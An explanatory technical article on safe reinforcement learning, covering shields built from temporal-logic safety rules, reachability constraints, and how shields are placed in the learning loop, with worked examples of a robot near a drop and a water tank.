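# Shielding and reachability constraints for safe reinforcement learning

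## Why learning by trial and error needs hard limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. It produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. A mistake in a game or a simulator does almost no harm, but a single bad trial on a machine that moves among people can do harm that no later learning repairs. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that addresses this problem, and two of its methods set hard limits on the learner. Shielding blocks any action that would break a formally stated rule. Reachability constraints require the learner to stay in situations where it can still avoid disaster. Both methods are based on the fact that a disaster often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens.

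### A robot near a drop

A wheeled robot works on a loading platform that ends in a drop. The control program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the number of free cells between the robot and the edge, and the robot's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the agent picks one of three *actions*: brake (speed falls by one), coast, or accelerate (speed rises by one, up to 3). The robot then moves at its new speed, and it falls if the move is longer than the free space ahead. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. In this example, the agent gains 10 for collecting a crate from the last cell before the edge and loses 1 for every step on the way, so reaching the crate in fewer steps gives a higher total reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

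The agent starts without a good policy, so it has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. It later favours the actions that led to high reward.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition model P and a reward function R. In state s the agent takes action a, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent receives R(s, a, s′). On the dry platform every move is certain. Spill some oil, and braking might work only nine times in ten. The agent's score for a whole run is the discounted return:

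r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. This objective treats a fall only as a low reward, so high enough rewards elsewhere can outweigh it.

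### Catastrophic, dangerous and safe states

A robot that has fallen off the platform is in a catastrophic state, which means it has broken the safety rule. A state is dangerous if the robot has not yet fallen but no policy can stop it from falling. A robot that brakes as hard as possible from speed v still travels v(v − 1)/2 more cells, which is three cells from speed 3, one from speed 2 and none from speed 1. A robot at speed 3 with only two free cells ahead is therefore in a dangerous state. A state is safe if some policy can avoid catastrophe from it forever, and the safe region is the set of all safe states.

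A safety check that looks only one step ahead misses this. If the robot is five cells from the edge at speed 3, coasting leaves it on the platform with two free cells ahead, so the check allows it. At the next step the check allows only braking, which leaves the robot in the last cell at speed 2. All three actions then send it over the edge. The robot could have stopped in time if it had started braking five cells out, but an agent exploring at random fails to brake there two times in three.

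How far ahead a safety check must look depends on the catastrophe. *Trial without Error* (2017), which had a human overseer block an agent's worst moves in Atari games, calls some catastrophes "locally avoidable". A one-step check is enough for these. The paddle in Pong, for example, can turn back just before it enters a forbidden zone. When a one-step check is not enough, the reason is usually momentum. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away.

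More states are dangerous when chance or an opponent can affect what happens next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a delivery drone flying between buildings in wind. One cell in its grid is dangerous because a gust could push the drone into a wall whichever useful direction it picks. Under the strict definition, the cell is dangerous even if such a gust is unlikely, because no policy can *guarantee* avoiding the wall.

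Terminology varies. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call states from which failure is unavoidable "irrecoverable". *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure must occur within k steps, so the robot at speed 3 with two free cells is in a 2-irrecoverable state. Some authors use "danger state" for any state close to a catastrophe, whether or not the agent can still escape.

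### What a penalty achieves

The obvious remedy is a negative reward for falling, but it has to be large enough. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small MDP in which every step carries a penalty of 1 and the agent should reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the optimal policy goes straight into that state, because that ends the run sooner. With a penalty above 2, the optimal policy goes to the goal.

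Thomas and colleagues work out a sufficient size for deterministic environments. Suppose that after a catastrophe the agent receives −C at every step forever, that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a doomed state leads to catastrophe within H steps. An action that enters a doomed state can earn at most r_max for H steps and −C ever after. A safe action earns at least r_min forever. The safe action always wins if

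C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the penalty per step must be about 0.11 for a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) but more than 1,023 for a short-sighted one (γ = 0.5). *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar threshold and warns about the same exponential growth.

A penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy safe, but it doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning. An agent without a model of its environment finds out about the penalty by incurring it, usually more than once. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return for each action in each state and judges a state by its best action. In the last cell at speed 2, all three actions are fatal, yet the state looks acceptable until the robot has tried every one. The same holds one step earlier, where two of the three actions are immediately fatal. If all estimates start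 at zero, the robot must fall five times before its estimate for coasting at five cells can reflect the drop, even if it replays its stored experience perfectly.

Agents that use neural networks can also forget the dangers they have learned to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) observed this even on toy problems in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied the deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network trained on a buffer of experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the buffer, the network's estimates drift, and the agent repeats the catastrophe. A table does not forget in this way. They added a second network that predicts imminent catastrophe from a permanent store of bad examples. This ended the relapses on the toy problems, but the agent still had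 to go through catastrophes to fill the store.

An agent can reduce safety violations by learning a model of its environment and trying actions in that model first. Thomas and colleagues did this with simulated walking robots, looking ten steps ahead, and recorded far fewer violations than several model-free methods. Some violations still occurred, and their algorithm collects its first data with a random policy.

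### What a limit on average cost achieves

The other common remedy separates safety from reward. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a constrained MDP, which adds one or more cost functions. The agent maximises expected return among the policies whose expected cost stays under a limit d, so the designer doesn't have to weigh a fall against a crate in a single reward function.

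A limit on expected cost still allows failures. If a fall has a cost of 1 and d = 0.01, a policy that drops the robot in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. If a thousand robots each run that policy once, about ten will fall. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run, whereas a car must keep its distance at every instant, and a good average distance doesn't prevent a crash. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that the constraint also averages over starting states, so a policy can be consistently unsafe from one rare starting state and still satisfy it. Variants that limit a bad percentile instead of the mean have the same defect.

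Some costs only need to be limited on average. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of 0.5, where the best permitted policy takes the costly action half the time. A classic shield would rule out this policy by always blocking that action. This sacrifices reward unnecessarily if the cost is battery charge or tyre wear, but few designers would accept the policy if the cost were a person's life. Disagreement about whether to average costs is mostly about which kind of cost people have in mind.

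A limit on every step is not enough by itself either. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers step-wise limits, where a step below the limit cannot make up for one above it. Its method still permits violations during exploration, but aims to make the total excess grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. That guarantee is useful where early mistakes are survivable, but the platform robot could be wrecked in the first episode.

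### Two kinds of hard limit

An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot tell a fatal action from a harmless one before trying it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever entering an undesirable state. Shields and reachability constraints can supply this knowledge, or at least state exactly which limits the agent must obey.

A shield is a component outside the learner that lets only actions judged safe reach the environment. Engineers compute it before training from a safety rule, often written in temporal logic (a formal language for rules about sequences of events), and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. They find the safe region by solving a game against the environment's worst possible responses. On the platform, a shield would block coasting and accelerating at five cells and speed 3 but allow every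 action at five cells and speed 1. The shield works from the first step of training. Its safety guarantee depends on the model, so if the platform is shorter than the model assumes, the robot can fall despite the shield.

A reachability constraint keeps the agent in states whose safety value is zero or below. The safety value of a state is the worst violation that lies ahead under the most cautious policy. If a violation is measured as the distance past the edge, the robot with two free cells at speed 3 has a safety value of 1, since even full braking carries it one cell too far. With five free cells, the value is −2. Because the value records the worst moment of the run, safe moments cannot offset a violation. If engineers who know the dynamics compute the value, the limit can hold from the start of training. Yu and colleagues instead learn the safety value from experience along with the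 policy, so their convergence proof applies to the policy at the end of training and does not rule out violations during training.

### Where the two ideas came from

Shielding grew out of factory control. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move from one discrete event to the next, where only some events are controllable. A supervisor watches the sequence and disables controllable events to keep the system within its legal behaviour. They proved that a least restrictive solution exists, one that forbids as little as possible. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the theory's reception ranged from indifference to hostility, and that one reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". They also recall that the theory soon ran into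 the problem of model size, since ten machines with five states each produce a model of about ten million states.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues sought to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing, which must never show green to both roads. The shield reads the controller's output and corrects it immediately, only when necessary and as little as possible. Earlier enforcement methods relied on pausing the system while they worked out a correction, which a shield cannot do. In a 2017 preprint, published at the AAAI conference in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the unverified circuit with a learning agent. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related scheme that uses a theorem prover.

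The reachability approach comes from control theory. Hsu and colleagues trace it to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed that one can ask how close a pursuer gets to an evader instead of whether it catches the evader. The safety value derives from this idea, which control theorists later built into Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. This analysis computes the states from which a system can stay safe even under the worst disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) includes a table of methods in which the earliest use for safe reinforcement learning dates from 2014. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) reports an early physical test in which a quadrotor learned in flight without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single moving point. Yu and colleagues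 introduced the reachability constraint into constrained reinforcement learning in 2022.

Work on shields continues. *RECREG* (October 2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (November 2026) both cite the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues.

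## From a written safety rule to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues gave the classical construction of a shield in 2017. It turns the safety rule into a finite-state machine that tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. It runs this machine alongside the model of the environment, then works backwards from every violation to the last moment when the agent could still have prevented it. The shield blocks any action that might take the agent past that moment.

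### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic can express "the robot is on a bomb" but not "the robot has been on a bomb for too long". Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds the missing notion of time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to check computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, an infinite sequence of steps at each of which some basic statements hold and others don't. With p and q standing for such statements, the main operators are:

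- X p ("next"): p holds one step from now.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Operators can be stacked, so XX p is a statement about two steps from now. One of the test environments of Alshiekh and colleagues is a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs, where the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Let b stand for "the robot is on a bomb", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The rule is then

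G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b).

At every step, the rule requires the robot to be off the bombs at that step, one step later or two steps later. If the robot is on a bomb for three steps in a row, all three parts are false and the rule is broken.

A shield can enforce this rule because every violation happens at a definite step. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) defines a *bad prefix* as a finite sequence of steps that violates the rule however it continues. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. For the bomb rule, any sequence that ends in three consecutive steps on a bomb is a bad prefix.

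The simplest safety properties, such as "the water level never falls below one litre", restrict each state on its own. Others, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", restrict what happens over several steps. A deadline is also a safety property, because it is violated as soon as it passes unmet.

Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Zhu and colleagues instead rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of basic statements. If the rewritten formula has no "until", it is a safety property. "Eventually" counts as an "until" here, because F p is short for "true until p". The bomb rule contains neither, so it is a safety property.

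### Adding memory to the state

A robot that has just rolled onto a bomb and a robot that has already been there for two steps can be in the same cell. The first may stay for another step and the second must leave at once, so the cell alone doesn't settle which actions are safe. The missing information is a count, and an automaton can keep it. An automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads one step of the trace at a time. The one for the bomb rule has four:

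| Consecutive steps on a bomb so far | Next step is off the bombs | Next step is on a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | broken |
| broken | broken | broken |

A trace satisfies the rule exactly if the automaton never enters "broken".

The product construction then pairs the automaton with the environment, so that each state consists of a cell and a count. This at most triples the number of unbroken states, from 81 cells to 243 pairs. It also turns a rule about sequences into a rule about single states: never enter a pair whose second part is "broken". Pairing them restores the assumption behind every MDP, that what can happen next depends only on the current state.

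Some dangerous states can be identified only in the product. For example, suppose the last two cells of a dead-end corridor are bombs. A robot that steps onto the first bomb has a count of 1 and can still back out. If it continues to the second bomb, its count is 2, and it can reach only bomb cells on its next move. The pair "second bomb, count 2" is therefore dangerous even though the robot hasn't broken the rule yet, so a shield has to stop the robot on the first bomb.

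Tracking a rule can take a lot of memory. Zhu and colleagues note that the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although the rules in most shielding experiments need only a handful of states. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) calculate how much memory a shield needs for rules about speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If the model records only positions, a rule about acceleration depends on three consecutive ones. They show that the shield needs to store only two, because it can test each possible next position as the third, and they prove that this bound is tight. On a road with 100 positions, this reduces the number of stored histories from a million to ten thousand.

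### A game against the worst case

The automaton tracks the rule but doesn't describe what the agent's actions do. Their effects are described by the safety abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters to the rule. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes every behavior the real environment can produce, though it may include others. It can also be very coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a simulated car that learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

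The abstraction contains no probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to turn an MDP into a two-player game by deleting the probabilities and adding an opponent. The agent chooses an action, the opponent chooses any outcome that the model permits, and the agent wins if the game never reaches a catastrophic state. The game includes an opponent because an absolute guarantee has to hold for every possible outcome, even if nothing in the world is hostile.

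This standard can be harsh. On the oily loading platform, braking works nine times in ten, but the opponent in the game can make the brakes fail every time. Every state in which the robot is moving is therefore dangerous, and the shield never allows a stationary robot to set off. For such cases, researchers developed shields that limit the probability of catastrophe instead of ruling it out.

A state of the full game combines a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction. It is catastrophic if the rule has been broken and the environment has behaved as the abstraction permits. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game, and Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state a "paradise state". Otherwise the opponent could win by making impossible moves, and no action would ever count as safe. The guarantee therefore lapses as soon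 as the real environment departs from the abstraction. Bloem and colleagues used the same approach for circuits in 2015. Their shield may do anything once a circuit breaks a property that the designers had assumed it would keep.

### Working backwards from catastrophe

The remaining task is to find every state from which the opponent can force a catastrophe. The algorithm starts with the catastrophic states and removes any action that could lead into one. A state with no actions left is also dangerous, so the algorithm removes the actions that could lead there too. It repeats this until there are no more actions to remove.

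```
for every state s:
    options[s] = number of actions available in s
lost  = all catastrophic states
queue = all catastrophic states

while queue is not empty:
    remove a state t from queue
    for every state s and action a that can lead to t:
        if a is not yet struck out in s:
            strike out a in s
            options[s] = options[s] - 1
            if options[s] = 0 and s is not in lost:
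                add s to lost and to queue

safe region = all states not in lost
allowed(s)  = all actions not struck out in s
```

On the dry platform, the algorithm removes all three actions in the last cell at speed 2 and adds that state to the lost set. It then adds the state with two free cells at speed 3, because braking, the only action left there, leads to the state just added. With five free cells at speed 3, it removes coasting and accelerating but not braking, so that state stays in the safe region with one allowed action.

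A naive algorithm would rescan the whole game after every change. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives the running time of this approach as proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, and describes how to avoid the rescanning by using the counters. Each state then enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm handles each transition at most once, and the running time is proportional to the number of transitions. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives the running time as proportional to the number of states, which is equivalent if each state has only a few transitions.

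A linear-time algorithm is fast only if the game is small. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the bomb grid in 2 seconds. But the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of variables in the rule, so Zhu and colleagues represent sets of states with compressed diagrams instead of listing each state.

### Why the shield works

Write Post(s, a) for the set of all states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and W for the safe region. The shield allows

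allowed(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W },

that is, the actions whose every possible outcome is again safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove three things about this set, on the condition that the agent starts in W and the environment behaves as the abstraction permits.

The shield never leaves the agent without an action. The algorithm moves a state to the lost set if all of its actions have been struck out, so every state in W has at least one allowed action. Every allowed action leads back into W, so the agent will have an allowed action at each later step too.

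The shield also prevents every violation. Any violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, when the automaton enters its "broken" state. All game states with a broken rule count as lost from the start, so they are outside W, and a shielded agent only moves between states in W.

The third result is that the shield blocks only the actions it must. After a blocked action, the opponent can force a violation. The proof constructs a second MDP that is consistent with everything observed so far and gives every move in the abstraction a non-zero probability. In that MDP, a violation follows the blocked action with non-zero probability, whatever the agent does later. Neither the abstraction nor the observations rule out this MDP, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety, even if the real environment would never behave so badly.

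How few actions a shield can block depends on the abstraction used to compute it. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide a continuous state space into grid cells and point out that their shield is as permissive as possible only with respect to that grid. A finer grid may allow more actions, but the shield takes longer to compute.

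A safety property always has a single most permissive set of allowed actions. If two strategies each keep the agent safe, allowing every action that either allows is also safe, because each step leads to a state from which at least one of them can keep the agent safe. Combining all safe strategies this way produces the shield.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the whole construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve. It should learn to save energy, which is a job for learning because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The safety rule concerns only the level and the valve. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL, with ∧ for "and", → for "implies" and one step per second:

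```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

Under the third line, a valve that is open now and closed one second later must also be closed two and three seconds from now, which makes three seconds in total. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

In the abstraction, between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed.

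Combining the rule with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states, which matches a simple count. The valve is either open or closed, and has been for one second, two seconds, or at least three, which makes six possibilities. With 100 water levels, that gives 600 states. The other two are one for all rule violations and one paradise state.

The upper limit follows from the worst case after opening. If the valve opens at level L, it has to stay open for three seconds, and the level may rise by 2 litres in each. In whole litres, the level must not exceed 99, so

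L + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, which gives L ≤ 93.

At level 94 the tank could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. For the lower limit, suppose the valve closes at level L. It has to stay closed for three seconds, and the level may fall by 1 litre in each. At least 1 litre must remain, so

L − 3 × 1 ≥ 1, which gives L ≥ 4.

A valve that opened because the tank was nearly empty must therefore stay open until the level reaches 4. Closing it at level 3 could drain the tank before the valve is allowed to open again.

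The same arithmetic fills in the whole shield:

| Valve setting so far | Dangerous levels | Allowed at the other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | none | stay closed from level 2 up; open up to level 93 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | stay closed |
| Closed for 1 second | 1 and 2 | stay closed |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | none | stay open up to level 97; close from level 4 up |
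| Open for 2 seconds | 98 and 99 | stay open |
| Open for 1 second | 96 to 99 | stay open |

Only nine combinations are dangerous, consistent with Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most of the game's states are winning and a few are not. The backward computation finds six of them in its first round. It finds the other three (levels 96 and 97 one second after opening, and level 2 one second after closing) in the second round, because they lead to states from the first. At level 96, safety depends on how long the valve has been open, which the automaton tracks. The state is safe after three seconds but dangerous after one.

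The limit of 93 also depends on the assumed flow rates. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at level 94 would raise the tank to 97 at most. The shield would still block this harmless action, because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres per second.

Building one shield for the water level and another for the valve, then allowing only the actions that both allow, can leave the agent with no allowed action. A shield for the level alone would permit opening the valve at level 97, because the level would be at most 99 a second later, when the valve could close again. A shield for the valve alone would permit opening it at any level, provided it has been closed for three seconds. Together they let the agent open the valve at 97. A second later the level may be 99, where the level shield allows only closing the valve and the valve shield allows only keeping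 it open.

Corsi and colleagues combine shields by intersecting their allowed actions, then running the backward computation again to remove every state that can end in a deadlock. Engineers can therefore prepare a shield for each possible obstacle in advance, and a robot can combine the relevant ones as it discovers obstacles. In their experiments, each combination took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

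### Goals without a deadline

The shield on the loading platform would let the robot stand still forever. Adding "eventually reach the crate", or F crate, to the rule would exclude this, but F crate is a liveness property, not a safety property. No finite sequence of steps is a bad prefix for it, because a robot that has not yet reached the crate might still reach it in the next step.

The simplest remedy is to set a deadline. Zhu and colleagues argue that many applications need one, because it isn't enough to require that something good eventually happens. "Reach the crate within 50 steps" is a safety property, and its automaton only has to count to 50. However, someone has to choose the deadline. If it is too short, no strategy can guarantee the goal, and longer deadlines make the game larger.

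A shield can keep a goal within reach even when the goal has no deadline. The formula F crate has no bad prefix, but in a given environment the crate can become unreachable at a definite moment, for example when the battery runs flat. The shield can treat such states as catastrophic and keep the agent away from them. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield of this type keeps the goal achievable from every state the agent visits, but states explicitly that the shield doesn't make the agent achieve it.

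Whether the agent reaches the goal depends on how it chooses among the allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions agents that follow an ε-greedy strategy, usually taking the best action they know but sometimes a random one. Such an agent eventually tries every action that the shield allows, which is enough to reach the goal under suitable assumptions, but an agent that has stopped exploring may never reach it.

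A shield that *enforces* the goal needs a rule for when to intervene, but the goal sets no deadline. For example, a robot that must eventually leave a room can leave after one step, two steps, or a thousand. A shield that allows every action allowed by any of these strategies lets the robot stay at every step, and therefore forever. Merging strategies in this way works for safety properties but not here, and there is no single most permissive shield. Any intervention may also be premature, because the agent might have left on its own a moment later.

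In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let the operator adjust the timing. Their shield shifts some of a trained policy's action probability towards actions that make progress towards the goal, and an enforcement parameter controls how much. A factory robot can then follow its own policy most of the time and head for the charging station more urgently when its battery is low. The authors prove that a suitable parameter brings the expected reward as close as desired to what the robot could get without a shield, provided the robot can reach every safe state from every other. A weak setting reduces the reward only slightly, but the robot also visits the required places less often.

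### Enforcing the wrong rule

All these proofs concern the formula, which can miss the harm its author had in mind. The bomb rule forbids three consecutive steps on a bomb. A robot that repeatedly spends two steps on a bomb and one step off it never breaks the rule, yet it spends two thirds of its time on bombs. This is harmless if the danger is a fuse that resets whenever the robot leaves, but if the danger is accumulated radiation, a correct shield still permits most of the harm.

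A rule can also cover one danger and leave out another. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that collects divers. Their rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The shielded agent never broke the rule. But the rule didn't cover the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy, so the submarine could follow it and still be hit by one of them.

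Cano and colleagues describe a subtler omission in the most common rule, "do not collide". In their example, a car drives between two walls and its controller chooses how far it moves in each step. Because the car can stop instantly, a shield against collisions would let it approach a wall at 6 metres per step and halt one metre away. The sudden stop could injure the passengers as badly as a crash. Limiting the change in speed to 2 metres per step adds this harm to the rule without changing the mathematics of the shield. The car must then slow from 6 to 4, then to 2, then to 0, covering another 6 metres on the way. At a speed of 6, any state with less than 6 metres of free space is therefore dangerous, although it is safe under the collision rule alone.

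The basic statements in a formula can also be wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the agent can hit the pedestrian while the labels still satisfy the formula.

Some errors appear only when parts of the rule conflict. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step. If there is methane, it must be off, because pumping could cause an explosion. The rule also includes the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and rewrites the specification.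 It first weakens the assumption to fit what has happened and checks whether any strategy can still satisfy the requirements. If none can, as is the case here, it also weakens the requirements as little as possible and computes a new shield.

An engineer can read the new formula to see which requirement was relaxed. This check is important because the smallest change to a formula may not be the least harmful one. The new formula may allow either the pump to run in methane or the water to rise, and the engineer cannot decide by logic alone whether a flood is better than an explosion.

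## Placing the shield in the learning loop

Besides computing the shield's allowed set, the designer must decide what happens when the agent tries to take a blocked action and what the agent should learn from the attempt. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed two arrangements. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

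### One step under each arrangement

The robot on the loading platform is moving at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, so braking is the only allowed action. With a pre-shield, the step runs like this:

1. The shield reads the state and outputs the list {brake}.
2. The agent sees the state and the list, and picks braking.
3. The robot slows to speed 2 and moves two cells, leaving three free. The reward is −1.
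4. The agent credits the reward to braking, and the shield updates its own memory, such as the valve timer in the water-tank example.

With a post-shield, the agent can still pick a fatal action:

1. The agent sees the state and picks accelerating.
2. The shield finds this unsafe and sends "brake" to the environment instead.
3. The robot slows and moves exactly as before, and the reward is again −1.
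4. The agent learns the reward, the new state and which action the shield executed. It now has one reward and two actions that could receive it.

A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one already trained without the shield. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that "masked" versions of several algorithms can do this, including the deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

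Masking sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all allowed actions b).

With three free cells at speed 2, accelerating is unsafe. If the policy gives braking a probability of 0.2, coasting 0.5 and accelerating 0.3, the mask sets accelerating to 0 and rescales braking to about 0.29 and coasting to about 0.71. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave a theoretical justification for masking, which programmers of game-playing agents already used to rule out illegal moves. The masked policy's gradient stays unbiased, so on average each update still points in the right direction.

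Leaving the mask out can also suppress valid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that have to learn which actions are invalid without a mask. Each update that makes an invalid action less likely also changes network weights that other states share. This can make the same action less likely in states that the agent has not yet visited, where it may be valid. For example, a robot that learned not to accelerate near the edge could also become less likely to accelerate in the open.

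In Q-learning, the mask must apply both when the agent chooses an action and when the update takes the highest Q-value in the next state. Otherwise, a blocked action that the agent has never tried could make the next state look better than it is.

A post-shield can also leave more of the decision to the agent. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent ranks several actions, such as accelerate, coast and brake, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield picks a different action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe. The agent can then update its estimates for every rejected action and the executed one, so a ranking of three unsafe actions yields four updates from a single step.

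### Which action gets the reward

The Q-learning update for action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let all estimates for the current state start at 0. Suppose the agent already values the next state correctly. From three free cells at speed 2, one coasting step costs 1 and the step after it collects the crate, so that state is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

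The agent picks accelerating and the shield brakes. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the credited action moves halfway there, to 3.1. If the agent also subtracts a penalty of 10 for the correction, the target is −3.8 and the estimate moves to −1.9. The result depends on which action the agent credits:

| What the agent credits | Braking | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to braking | 3.1 | 0 |
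| Reward to accelerating | 0 | 3.1 |
| Reward to braking, reward minus penalty to accelerating | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| Reward minus penalty to braking | −1.9 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent will brake by itself next time. In the second, it prefers accelerating, and each repetition moves its value estimate for that action closer to 6.2, although actually accelerating here would send the robot over the edge two steps later. This does no harm as long as the shield is active, because picking "accelerate" makes the robot brake. The third row separates the two actions fastest. The last row is a bug because it penalizes the only safe action. The agent therefore keeps proposing unsafe actions, and every correction makes braking look worse. The agent also values the state at 0 instead of 6.2 and may learn to avoid it.

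*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action. This works well for Q-learning, which can learn from actions it didn't choose, but less well for PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say that on-policy algorithms such as PPO must store the proposed action. The agent then in effect learns to act in an environment that the shield makes safe.

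*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of crediting the reward on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Crediting the proposed action with the reward minus a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and a constant penalty was enough. Crediting the executed action helped when the shield chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it chose a random one, most visibly with PPO. A random replacement is often an action the current policy would rarely have picked. The paper warns that in other environments a penalty may need careful tuning, or may fail because the agent finds a way to exploit it.

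### Projection to the nearest safe action

A drone's thrust or a car's steering angle can take any value in a range, so the shield cannot check all actions one by one. Many post-shields for such systems, which control engineers call safety filters, use projection. They execute the safe action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the safe action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖².

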